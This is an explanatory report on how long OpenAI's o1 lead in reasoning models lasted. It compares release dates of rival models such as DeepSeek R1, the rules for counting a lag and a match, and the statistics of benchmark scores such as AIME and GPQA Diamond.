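# Measuring how long OpenAI's lead in reasoning models lasted

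## The o1 release, the models that followed, and the tests used to compare them

OpenAI o1 is a large language model that works through a problem in writing, often at length, before it answers. OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee called it "easily the biggest jump in reasoning capabilities since the original GPT-4". On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company then little known abroad, released R1 and described its performance as "on par with OpenAI-o1" (DeepSeek, 2025). The 130 days between the two releases are the source of the common claim that OpenAI's lead in reasoning models lasted four months, compared with about a year for GPT-4's lead.

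OpenAI's lead can fairly be put at about four months on the usual count, from o1-preview to R1, but other defensible counts range from a few weeks to more than half a year. DeepSeek (2024) put a preview of R1 online on 20 November, 69 days after o1-preview, and claimed that it matched o1-preview on two mathematics tests. Counting instead from the full o1, which reached ChatGPT on 5 December, gives a lead of 46 days over R1. A stricter count could end only when a rival was plainly ahead of o1, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, 194 days after o1-preview. Even one tester's verdict depends on the version of o1 being compared. Lee (2025), in *I spent two days testing DeepSeek R1*, placed R1 above o1-preview but below o1-pro, a mode of o1 that cost $200 a month.

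### What was new about o1

A language model writes its output one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Before o1, most models began answering immediately unless told otherwise. Researchers had known since 2022 that adding "let's think step by step" to a question improved the results, because the model could build on the intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. But the user usually had to ask for these steps, and the earlier models tended to lose track of their reasoning on long problems.

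A reasoning model is a language model trained through reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of thought before it answers. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes OpenAI's use of this method at large scale. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, a grader scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

OpenAI did not publish its recipe. The clearest public account of how such training can work comes from DeepSeek's own researchers, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*. They first trained a forerunner, R1-Zero, on questions with checkable answers. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. A program then graded every attempt, comparing the final number with the known answer or running the code against a set of tests. The training process turned each attempt's reward $r_i$ into an "advantage",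 a measure of how much better it did than the other attempts at the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Apart from a small formatting requirement, the reward depends only on the final answer. Yet over 10,400 training steps, the responses grew much longer, and the model began to check its earlier work and try a second approach when the first failed. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1 itself went through further stages, partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes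 mixed Chinese with English.

The other novelty was that scores rose with thinking time. In OpenAI's plots, o1's accuracy on competition mathematics climbed steadily with the computing power spent on training and with the computing power spent on answering. The horizontal axes were logarithmic, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the computing power. DeepSeek found the same pattern in its November preview. *Reasoning Revealed*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, states that the preview's accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 21% with under 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 66.7% with more than 100,000. This complicates any comparison, since a reasoning model's score depends on the effort setting. OpenAI ran o1 at the highest setting for its September results unless it noted otherwise.

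OpenAI also hid o1's raw chain of thought and showed users a summary instead. It listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the text. Rivals therefore had o1's results and a general description of the method, but little of the reasoning text they might have trained on. DeepSeek's preview showed its reasoning in full.

### The dated timeline

| Date | Company | Event |
|---|---|---|
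| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | Releases o1-preview and o1-mini in ChatGPT and to some developers |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek | Opens R1-Lite-Preview to the public on its website |
| 27 November 2024 | Alibaba | Releases QwQ-32B-Preview |
| 5 December 2024 | OpenAI | Releases the full o1 in ChatGPT |
| 17 December 2024 | OpenAI | Begins to offer o1 to developers through its API |
| 19 December 2024 | Google | Releases Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as a preview |
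| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI | Announces o3 and o3-mini |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek | Releases R1 |
| By 21 January 2025 | Moonshot AI | Launches Kimi k1.5 |
| 21 January 2025 | Google | Updates Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
| 31 January 2025 | OpenAI | Releases o3-mini |
| 17 February 2025 | xAI | Launches Grok 3 |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic | Releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| 25 March 2025 | Google | Releases Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model |
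| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | Releases o3 |

The name "o1" covers several models, so a claim that a rival "matched o1" is ambiguous unless it specifies the version. In September OpenAI published scores for two of them: o1-preview, which people could use that day, and a stronger o1 that was still in development. The stronger model arrived in ChatGPT on 5 December (Metz, 2024). OpenAI (2024) ran some of the tests in its system card, a safety report published with the model, on a "near-final" version rather than the released one. Twelve days after the ChatGPT release, developers got another version, which OpenAI (2024) described as newly post-trained, meaning that the company had repeated the last stages of training. OpenAI said this version used on average 60% fewer reasoning tokens than o1-preview.

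A model's release can also come long after its announcement. OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December 2024 in a livestream that Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, followed minute by minute. Only safety researchers could apply for access at that point, under the *Early Access Terms* (2024) that OpenAI published the same day. OpenAI made the smaller o3-mini generally available six weeks later (OpenAI, 2025), but the full o3 came out 117 days after the livestream, nearly as long as the interval between o1-preview and R1. Google's labels create a similar but smaller problem, since Google dates the experimental Gemini 2.5 Pro to 25 March 2025 and the stable version to 17 June, twelve weeks later.

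Several of the followers were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the model's trained parameters and run it on their own machines. The term is weaker than "open source" is for ordinary software, since the training data usually stay private. QwQ was the first open-weight follower in the table. Willison's *QwQ* (2024) described it as "clearly inspired" by o1 and noted that it was already available as a 20-gigabyte download. R1-Lite-Preview was available only on DeepSeek's website, with a limit of 50 messages a day and a promise of open models later. DeepSeek kept that promise with R1, whose licence permits commercial use and allows other developers to train their own models on its output. Kimi k1.5 came out at almost the same time as R1, and The Decoder's *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi k1.5, China's next o1 competitor* (2025) presented it as a second Chinese challenger to o1.

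Because R1's weights are open, researchers can still download it and run new tests on it. OpenAI has retired o1-preview and o1-mini from its API, and Google scheduled Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking for shutdown in December 2025. Comparisons with o1-preview therefore depend almost entirely on scores recorded while it was available.

### What the tests contain

The comparison between o1 and its rivals relies mostly on five tests, which no longer separate the leading models of 2026. Older tests had already lost their usefulness in the same way. In September 2024, OpenAI said the best models did so well on MATH and GSM8K, two older sets of mathematics problems, that these no longer helped tell models apart, so it used AIME instead.

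AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a three-hour exam for strong secondary-school students in the United States and a qualifying round for the national olympiad. Each paper has 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so grading is easy. There are two papers a year, so "AIME 2024" normally means 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points. In the first problem of the first 2024 paper, a woman walks nine kilometres and stops at a coffee shop for the same length of time on each outing. Including the stop, the outing takes four hours at one walking speed and two hours and 24 minutes at a speed two kilometres an hour faster. Students must find how long it takes at half a kilometre an hour above the first speed, which is 204 minutes. The later problems are far harder, and most need an idea that the wording does not suggest.

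GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Each has four options, so blind guessing would score 25%. Specialists wrote the questions, and the Diamond set keeps those that other specialists answered correctly but most skilled people from outside the field got wrong, even with a web search. A typical chemistry question describes a series of reactions and asks for the final product. Difficulty for a model varies considerably by subject. In September 2024, o1 answered 93% of the physics questions correctly and 65% of the chemistry questions.

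Codeforces is a website that runs timed programming contests, in which entrants write short programs to solve algorithmic puzzles, for instance finding the cheapest route through a network under some awkward constraint. It has no fixed set of questions. Entrants receive a rating on a scale like the Elo system in chess, where the expected result of $A$ against $B$ depends on the gap between their ratings:

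$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 400 points means an expected win about ten times in eleven. By OpenAI's conversion, a rating of 1,258 is higher than those of 62% of human competitors, and 1,673 is higher than those of 89%. OpenAI calculated its models' ratings by simulating past contests rather than entering live ones, and it allowed ten submissions per problem. Such choices affect the rating. OpenAI rated o1-preview at 1,258, while DeepSeek's comparison in November listed it at 1,428.

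LiveCodeBench also draws on programming contests, but it records each problem's publication date. By early 2025 it had collected 880 problems. A tester can use only problems published after a model's training data ended, so the model cannot have seen the solutions. The size of the test therefore depends on the dates chosen. Guo and colleagues used problems from August 2024 to January 2025, a few hundred at most. OpenAI's launch posts for o1 include no LiveCodeBench score, though they include one for LiveBench, a different test with a similar name.

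SWE-bench Verified comes closest to a programmer's ordinary work. Its 500 tasks are real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the project's code and the text of the request, and must change the code so that failing tests pass and nothing else breaks. A typical task might be to find and fix a date function, somewhere in thousands of files, that returns the wrong result for one unusual input. "Verified" means that human developers screened the tasks and removed those that were unfair or too vague to solve. The benchmark tests rather different skills from the contest problems, and DeepSeek had trained R1 less for it. Guo and colleagues explain that they used little large-scale reinforcement learning on such tasks because grading them takes so long.

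Apart from Codeforces, the usual score on all of these is pass@1, the share of questions that a model answers correctly with one attempt each. Since a model's output varies from run to run, testers often make many runs and average them. For $n$ questions with $k$ attempts each, where $c_q$ is the number of correct attempts at question $q$:

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n}\frac{c_q}{k}$$

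For the other common score, cons@64, the model answers each question 64 times, and only its most common answer counts. If 20 of the 64 attempts are right and the wrong answers are spread over many different numbers, the question adds 0.31 to the pass@1 total but a full point to the cons@64 total.

The vote raised o1's AIME score from 74% to 83%, but its GPQA Diamond score only from 77.3% to 78.0%, and on the biology questions it did slightly worse than single attempts. This is probably because AIME has a thousand possible answers, so wrong answers rarely match, while GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so a tempting wrong one can get most of the votes. OpenAI's announcement for general readers quoted the 83% without saying that it came from a vote. Comparing that figure with a rival's pass@1 would overstate o1's advantage by about nine points.

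## Choosing the start date, the end date and the rule for a match

A lag is the time between a leader reaching a given level and a rival matching it. Measuring one means choosing a start date, an end date and a rule for what counts as a match. For o1, plausible choices give lags ranging from 34 to 194 days.

| Start of the count | Days to R1-Lite-Preview (20 November 2024) | Days to R1 (20 January 2025) | Days to Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 March 2025) |
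|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024: OpenAI releases o1-preview and publishes o1's scores | 69 | 130 | 194 |
| 5 December 2024: o1 reaches ChatGPT | – | 46 | 110 |
| 17 December 2024: o1 reaches developers through the API | – | 34 | 98 |

For example, the 130 days are the 18 left in September, the 92 from October to December and the first 20 in January. Two cells are empty because R1-Lite-Preview came out before the full o1.

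### When the count starts

The usual starting date is 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and published scores for the stronger o1, which it didn't release until December. On the AIME 2024 mathematics exam, with one attempt per question, o1-preview scored 44.6% and o1 scored 74.4%. DeepSeek compared R1 with o1 rather than o1-preview, so the four-month figure is the time between the publication of o1's scores and the release of R1.

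A lead can reasonably be counted from the day a score is announced, because the announcement dates the capability itself and shows rivals that the goal is within reach. But outsiders cannot check such a score, and a company could lengthen its lead just by announcing early. If this rule is used for o1, it must also be used for o3. The o3 lead then starts with the December 2024 livestream and is 117 days longer than if it were counted from the model's release, whichever rival ended it. The rule also makes R1 look less impressive. OpenAI had announced o3's results a month before R1 came out on 20 January, so DeepSeek had caught up with the September announcement but not with the latest one.

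Counting from the release of o1-preview avoids relying on scores that nobody can check, but access to the model was restricted. Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024) reported that certain paying customers could send a limited number of queries a week, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was already promising a much better o1 "in the coming months". On launch day, Metz (2024) quoted the company's warning that the model could not yet browse the web or accept uploaded files and images. DeepSeek also restricted its preview, to 50 messages a day. If the count starts with a restricted preview, it should be able to end with one too. The lead over DeepSeek is then 69 days, provided that DeepSeek's own results on two mathematics tests are good enough evidence of a match.

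The first December date matters to ChatGPT's users, and the second to independent testers, who generally need API access to run a model through their own software. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses the second date when it counts how long each model stayed on top. For some models, its data file gives both the date of the tested version and an earlier publication date. These are 12 days apart for o1 and 117 days apart for o3, so mistakenly using the earlier date would add almost four months to o3's lead. There is a smaller discrepancy in another Epoch AI table, which dates the first Gemini 2.5 Pro to 31 March 2025, six days after Google's own date.

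### When it ends, and which rivals can end it

R1 is an unusually convenient end point because DeepSeek released the model and its weights on the same day. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the kind of release matters a great deal, since the stable version came 12 weeks after the experimental one. The gap from o1-preview to the experimental Gemini is 194 days, and by coincidence so is the gap from the full o1 in ChatGPT to the stable Gemini. Mixing the two kinds of release gives 110 days (full o1 to experimental Gemini) or 278 days (o1-preview to stable Gemini), so it is best to use the same kind at both ends.

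Which rivals count depends on the purpose of the measurement. A company looking for a supplier will accept any firm. Someone studying export controls on computer chips needs the lag for Chinese firms, and someone worried about what people do with downloaded models needs it for open-weight models. Adding rivals to a group can shorten the lag but cannot lengthen it, because the first match from the original group still counts.

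R1 was both Chinese and open-weight, so the same 130 days can measure the lag for Chinese models and the lag for open-weight models, which often differ. The earliest Chinese candidate, R1-Lite-Preview, was not downloadable. The earliest open-weight candidate, if its scores were high enough to qualify, was Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, released 76 days after o1-preview. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

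### Model tenure and firm lead

"How long did the lead last?" can refer to a model or to a company. Model tenure is how long one model stays the best available, and it ends even if the model that overtakes it comes from the same firm. Firm lead is how long a company has the best model, counting its successive models together.

Epoch AI's count measures how long each model ranked first on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of capability that the group estimates from over 50 benchmarks. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from 12 September 2024, and o1 then led for 98 days until Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook it. (The September leader was o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller and cheaper reasoning model, because its estimated score was about one point above o1-preview's.) Since o1 is also an OpenAI model, the company's lead over its rivals is the sum of the two periods, 194 days.

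Buyers can use tenure to estimate how soon a new model will be out of date. It is a poor measure of a company's advantage, because a firm that releases a better model every two months will have short tenures even if no competitor comes close. Tenure also depends on the rule for choosing the start date. If announcements set the dates, o1's tenure lasted 99 days, from 12 September to the presentation of o3 on 20 December. This period overlaps Epoch AI's 98-day period by only three days, so the similar totals do not confirm each other.

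### What counts as a match

A rival could count as having caught up when its score is within the margin of error of the leader's, when its score is equal, or only when it is clearly better. Epoch AI used a margin of error to measure how far open-weight models trailed the best models between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day $t$ in that period, the researchers took the open-weight model with the highest ECI so far. They then looked for the most recent date $s$ on which the best model of the time was not significantly better than it. The gap for that day is

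$$g(t) = t - \max\{\, s \le t : \Pr(E_{\text{open}}(t) > E_{\text{best}}(s)) \ge 0.05 \,\}$$

where $E$ is a model's ECI. The probability comes from resampling. Epoch AI redrew its whole collection of benchmark scores at random many times, with some scores repeated and others left out, and estimated every model's ECI afresh each time. The probability is the share of these redraws in which the open-weight model came out ahead.

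The average gap was four months under the first rule and six months when the open-weight model's central estimate had to be strictly higher. The first rule favors the follower, which can count as having caught up even if the older model beats it in 94% of the redraws. It favors the follower more when there are few test results, because wider margins of error make more pairs of models indistinguishable and so shrink the measured gap.

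A simple comparison of scores has a different weakness, which is that a very small change in the scores can greatly change the measured lag. In Epoch AI's data to June 2026, o3 and xAI's Grok 4 have the same ECI, 147.10, so Grok 4 equalled o3 on 9 July 2025, 84 days after o3's release. But Epoch AI re-estimates all the scores as it adds models and benchmarks, and its data of 1 September 2026 give o3 147.06 and Grok 4 146.91. On those figures, no rival reached o3's level until Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, 216 days after o3's release. A difference of 0.15 points, about a tenth of the margin of error on either score, makes the lag more than twice as long.

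The strictest rule, under which a lead ends only when a rival is significantly better, makes leads longer instead. Epoch AI says several of its tenures would grow "moderately" under this rule. Uncertainty in the scores therefore shortens or lengthens a lag depending on the rule, so it is more honest to report the lag under both rules.

Even under the same matching rule, the choice of index can change the result greatly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* measures the gap from each leading open-weight model to the earliest closed model with the same score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which also combines several tests. The gaps it finds for 2026 are about 2 to 3.5 months. The smallest, 2.2 months, is for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which equalled Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the ECI, V4 Pro is eight and a half months behind, because OpenAI's GPT-5 had already passed its score of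 149.24 in August 2025.

### The threshold method

Judging a lead from one pair of models leaves a lot to chance. The threshold method spreads the measurement over many score levels, and usually over many tests. To compare open-weight models with closed ones, which their makers offer only through their own services, it works like this:

1. Choose a test for which comparable scores exist for most of the important models in both groups.
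2. Fix a series of score levels, such as every five percentage points from 5% upward.
3. For each level, find the first closed model that reached it, and start the count on that model's release date.
4. Find the first open-weight model that reached the same level, and stop the count on its release date.
5. Discard the pair if some untested model probably got there first and would change the gap substantially. If the same two models form a pair at several levels of one test, keep only one of these pairs.
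6. Assign each remaining gap to a date, and draw a trend through the gaps from all the tests.

On several benchmarks, o1-preview was the first closed model to cross certain levels, and R1 was later the first open-weight model to cross some of them. Each of these benchmarks gives a gap of 130 days, or 4.3 months.

The method can also give one rival two different lags. In OpenAI's September results for AIME 2024, GPT-4o, the company's main model before o1, scored 9.3%, o1-preview scored 44.6% and o1 scored 74.4%. With levels every five points, o1-preview was the first to cross the seven levels from 10% to 40%, and o1 was the first to cross the six from 45% to 70%. R1 crossed all 13 at once in January. If these four were the only models in the comparison, the lag would be 130 days at the lower levels and 46 days at the upper ones, counting o1 from its arrival in ChatGPT. The 13 levels would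 supply only two data points, because they compare only two pairs of models.

QwQ-32B-Preview came out 54 days before R1, so at any level it reached, the lag behind o1-preview falls from 130 days to 76. The measured lag is too long if the comparison omits an early follower and too short if it omits an early leader. Step 5 is meant to catch such omissions, but it is the least objective part of the method because someone has to guess how an untested model would have scored.

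Luck adds another bias, because scores vary from run to run and the first model to cross a level will often be one that scored slightly above its true ability. If five closed models are all a little below some level and each has a 30% chance of crossing it by luck, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%. If testers have tried only one open-weight model of the same ability, its chance is 30%. The measured lead will then tend to start too early and end too late, even though the two groups are equally good. Testers usually run more closed models than open-weight ones, so this bias probably makes open-weight models look further behind than they are. Averaging many runs of each model reduces it.

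### Backward-looking and forward-looking gaps

Step 6 also involves an implicit choice about whether to assign the 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1 to September 2024 or to January 2025. Assigning them to September gives a forward-looking gap, which is the time followers needed to equal the best model at the time, while assigning them to January gives a backward-looking gap, which is the age of the leading model that the best follower had just equalled.

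People who ask how long a lead will last want the forward-looking gap, but nobody can know it yet for today's best model. An estimate from recent data will be too short. Suppose that closed models crossed ten new levels a month ago, and open-weight models have since reached two of them. Both completed gaps are shorter than a month. The other eight gaps may last half a year, but a simple average leaves them out because they haven't ended. Backward-looking gaps avoid this problem because they include only levels that a follower has reached, so this month's figure is comparable with last year's.

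The backward-looking and forward-looking gaps can differ widely at the same moment. In January 2025, the backward-looking gap between R1 and o1-preview was a little over four months. OpenAI had just presented o3, and on Epoch AI's scores no open-weight model reached o3's level until Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026, 13 months after OpenAI presented o3 and more than nine months after its release. A prediction of o3's lead over open-weight models based on the four-month gap would have been too short by a factor of at least two.

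The gap in points gives a rough forward-looking estimate. During the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight model was on average 8 ECI points below the best model overall, according to Epoch AI, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. If open-weight models keep improving at that rate, they will need 8/14 of a year, or about seven months, to reach the level of today's leader. This is longer than both backward-looking averages for the same period, which are four and six months.

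### OpenAI's private head start

All the dates so far are public ones, but OpenAI had been working on reasoning models for much longer. The best evidence comes from *An Alien Mind*, in which OpenAI's chief scientist writes that in mid-2023 a project called RLSlow produced the first results that made the researchers confident they could scale up the training of reasoning models (Pachocki, 2026). That was about 14 months before o1-preview. His account is first-hand, but he wrote it three years after the results, and it describes a promising result rather than a model as good as o1.

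The work leading up to that result began even earlier. According to TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you*, Hunter Lightman joined the company in 2022 and worked on MathGen, a team that taught models to solve problems from secondary-school mathematics competitions. In Sequoia Capital's interview after the launch, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown said that o1 followed years of research, much of which had failed. Lightman became convinced of the new method when a model trained with it beat all of his team's special-purpose systems on mathematics tests. Reading the model's chains of thought, he saw it backtrack after making a mistake, which he had not expected a language model to do. Neither Brown nor Lightman said when this happened.

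Press reports from before the launch are consistent with a long head start, but they are weaker evidence. In November 2023 Hetzner (2023) relayed a Reuters story, based on two anonymous sources, that OpenAI staff had written to the board about a discovery in a project called Q* shortly before the board dismissed Altman. OpenAI denied that the staff's concerns had led to the dismissal. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) described Strawberry, the project that became o1, as the current version of Q*. It also reported that, the day before his dismissal, Altman had spoken of an advance in the "last couple of weeks". If he meant the same research, he was probably referring to a later result than Pachocki's, and the head start counted from then is nearer ten months. The strongest report from the period is Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code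 name ‘Strawberry’* (2024), based on an internal document about the project that reporters saw in May 2024. It shows that the work was under way at least three months before the launch, but not how well it was going.

Public dates cannot show how far ahead OpenAI was in research, because each company also chooses how long to wait before it releases anything. Let $d_O$ be the time OpenAI took from its first convincing result to a public release, and $d_D$ the time DeepSeek took. Then

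$$\text{research lag} = \text{public lag} + d_O - d_D$$

The public lag is 4.3 months, and $d_O$ is about 14 months by Pachocki's account. DeepSeek has not said when its own method first worked, but it put a preview online two months before R1, so $d_D$ was at least two months and the research lag was at most about 16 months. If $d_D$ was also about 14 months, the research lag was about the same as the public lag. DeepSeek would then have had its first convincing result in late 2023, well before o1 was public. That seems unlikely, but no public date rules it out.

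The public lag also depends on what rivals learn from the leader's release. From 12 September 2024 every rival knew that OpenAI's general approach worked at large scale, even though OpenAI hid the reasoning text. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Brown compared hiding that text to keeping a leading model's weights private. The 130 days therefore partly measure how fast DeepSeek could follow a public demonstration. They do not show how long DeepSeek would have needed if OpenAI had kept o1 secret.

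## Making two models' scores comparable

Every matching rule compares two scores, and the comparison is fair only if both models answered the same questions with the same number of attempts, the same tools and a similar amount of thinking. Companies choose these conditions themselves and seldom state them all next to the score, so two models may appear to match only because they were tested under different conditions.

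### Attempts per question

On AIME 2024, o1 scored 74.4% with one attempt per question (pass@1) and 83.3% with a vote among 64 answers (cons@64). OpenAI also reported a score of 93%, which it got by generating 1,000 answers per question and picking the best with a trained scoring function.

Whether a rival caught up can depend on which of these scores is used. DeepSeek reported 52.5% on the same exam for its November preview, with one attempt per question. That is above o1-preview's 44.6% with one attempt but below its 56.7% with a vote among several attempts. The 69-day lag assumes that DeepSeek's model matched o1-preview, but on this exam it did not if o1-preview gets a vote and DeepSeek's model gets only one attempt.

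No fixed correction converts between single-attempt scores and voting scores, because the gain from voting varies by model. On AIME 2024, voting added 4 points to GPT-4o's score, 12 to o1-preview's and 9 to o1's. The gain is largest when a model solves many of the problems on some attempts but not others, and small when it nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

OpenAI's charts show the pass@1 score as a solid bar and the extra points from voting as a shaded section on top. OpenAI's first o1 post explained the shading in a caption, but readers often miss what it means, according to Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*.

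### The dispute over Grok 3

A chart of this kind started a public quarrel in February 2025. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reported a cons@64 score of 93.3% for the reasoning version of its new model, Grok 3, on AIME 2025, an exam that was only a week old. As Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* explains, the chart compared this with a single-attempt score of about 87% for OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort. With single attempts, Grok 3 scored 77.3% and the smaller Grok 3 mini scored 82%, both below o3-mini.

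Boris Power, who worked on applied research at OpenAI, accused the Grok team of cheating and wrote that o3-mini was "better in every eval". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied, "We just used the same method you guys used". LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading* (2025) reproduces both posts.

Babuschkin was right that OpenAI had published charts with shading for scores reached by voting, but OpenAI had given the vote to its older model, to show that o3-mini could beat o1 without one. The figures are consistent with this: OpenAI reported 83.6% on AIME 2024 for o3-mini at high effort, just above the 83.3% that o1 had reached with a vote. In xAI's chart, the vote made the new model look better than a rival scored without one.

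But Power's claim about "every eval" went too far. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Grok 3 mini in its usual mode beat o3-mini at high effort on AIME 2024, GPQA and LiveCodeBench. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Grok Grok*, called the chart "not a fair comparison" but also "not lying", which seems right given that xAI disclosed the method. Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap* objected instead that xAI had shown only four tests of reasoning, while DeepSeek and Google had launched their reasoning models with 10 to 20, and that no outsider knew how much computing was used for each bar.

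The two ways of scoring give very different lags. With the vote, xAI had overtaken o3-mini less than three weeks after o3-mini's release. With single attempts, Grok 3 was still 4.4 points below o1, which had been in ChatGPT since December and scored 81.7% on the same exam at medium effort. That gap is a little more than one question out of 30 and could easily be due to chance.

### How much chance can explain

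An exam's questions are a small sample of those that could have been asked, so a model that scores 75% on one set of 30 questions would probably score somewhat differently on another set of the same difficulty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to calculate the size of this variation.

Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of answering a randomly chosen question correctly. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average score is $p$. The average of the squared score is also $p$, because 1 and 0 are their own squares. The variance of one question's score is therefore $p - p^2$, or $p(1-p)$. Averaging over $n$ independent questions divides the variance by $n$, and the standard error is its square root:

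$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a model that scores 75%, with one attempt per question, this gives

$$\text{AIME 2024: } \sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{30}} \approx 0.079 \qquad \text{GPQA Diamond: } \sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{198}} \approx 0.031$$

The standard error is about 8 points on AIME 2024 and about 3 on GPQA Diamond. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so a score of 75% on AIME is compatible with a true ability between about 60% and 90%.

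A comparison needs the standard error of the gap between two models, $A$ and $B$:

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions. If $\rho$ is zero, the standard error of a gap on AIME is about 11 points. But models tend to miss the same questions, and a correlation of 0.5 lowers the standard error to 8 points. Even then, a lead has to be about 15 points, or five questions, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

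Several claimed wins over o1 are far smaller than that. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek reported 79.8% for R1 and 79.2% for o1, a difference of less than a fifth of one question. Moonshot AI reported 77.5% for Kimi k1.5 and 74.4% for o1. The eight-point lead of DeepSeek's November preview over o1-preview is also within one standard error. All three results are consistent with the rival matching OpenAI's model, but none shows that the rival was better.

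It is less clear whether Grok 3 outperformed o1 on GPQA Diamond. xAI reported 84.6%, apparently with a vote, which is 6.6 points above o1's 78.0% with a vote. If the two models' scores are uncorrelated, the standard error of this gap is 3.9 points and the gap is not significant. A correlation of 0.5 lowers the standard error to 2.8 points, which makes the gap significant. Calculating the actual correlation requires both models' results on each question, but companies usually publish only the totals.

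Averaging many runs of a model helps less than one might expect. Let $x_q$ be the model's probability of solving question $q$, and let $k$ be the number of attempts at each question. The variance of the average score is then

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x_q) + \frac{\text{E}[x_q(1-x_q)]}{k}\right)$$

The first term comes from the choice of questions and the second from the model's inconsistency between attempts. More attempts shrink only the second, so reducing the standard error past a certain point takes more questions. For example, if a model always solves 18 of the 30 AIME questions, solves nine of them half the time and never solves the other three, its average is 75%. The standard error is 7.9 points with one attempt per question and 6.2 with 64, and it can't fall below 6.1 however many attempts the model makes. In Miller's example, where the questions range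 evenly from impossible to certain, unlimited attempts remove two thirds of the variance, which reduces the standard error by about 42%.

Small gaps are still a problem for newer models. When Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, the differences in their headline scores were tiny. Lambert writes in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that these differences "settled nothing about which model to use".

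### Leaked questions and a test on a new exam

The AIME 2024 questions and answers were online months before OpenAI released o1-preview. Any of the models in this comparison could have been trained on them, or their developers could have used the exam to choose between versions. If this raised every score equally, the ranking would stay the same, but some companies may filter their training data more carefully than others, which would make the increases unequal.

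*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by testing models on competitions as soon as they had taken place. Students sat the two AIME 2025 exams on 6 and 12 February, according to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents that uses the exams as a test. OpenAI had already released o1 and o3-mini, and DeepSeek had released R1, so none of these models could have been trained on the new questions before release.

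The researchers ran each model with its maker's recommended settings on the 30 questions, collected four answers to each question and averaged the results without voting. A program compared the final answers with the official ones, and a language model checked them again. The researchers reviewed any answer on which the two disagreed. They typically finished testing within hours or days of a competition, too soon for a company to retrain a model on the questions. They also used the February 2025 round of HMMT, a harder competition run by students at Harvard and MIT.

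| Model | AIME 2025 | Reported 95% margin | HMMT, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high effort) | 86.7% | ±6.1 | 67.5% |
| o1 (medium effort) | 81.7% | ±6.9 | 48.3% |
| o3-mini (medium effort) | 76.7% | ±7.6 | 53.3% |
| R1 | 70.0% | ±8.2 | 41.7% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 33.3% | ±8.4 | 18.3% |

R1 had been level with o1 on AIME 2024, but it scored 11.7 points lower on the new exam, a gap of three and a half questions, and almost 7 points lower on HMMT. This is evidence that o1 was still better at math when R1 came out, and that DeepSeek's comparison on the older exam made R1 look closer to o1 than it was.

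The margins of error in the table make the evidence look stronger than it is. Balunovic and colleagues calculated them as if a model's four answers to each question were independent, so 30 questions counted as 120. Miller warns against this because a model that fails a question once will probably fail it again. The correct margin for o1 could be anywhere from 6.9 to 13.8 points, depending on how consistent its answers were.

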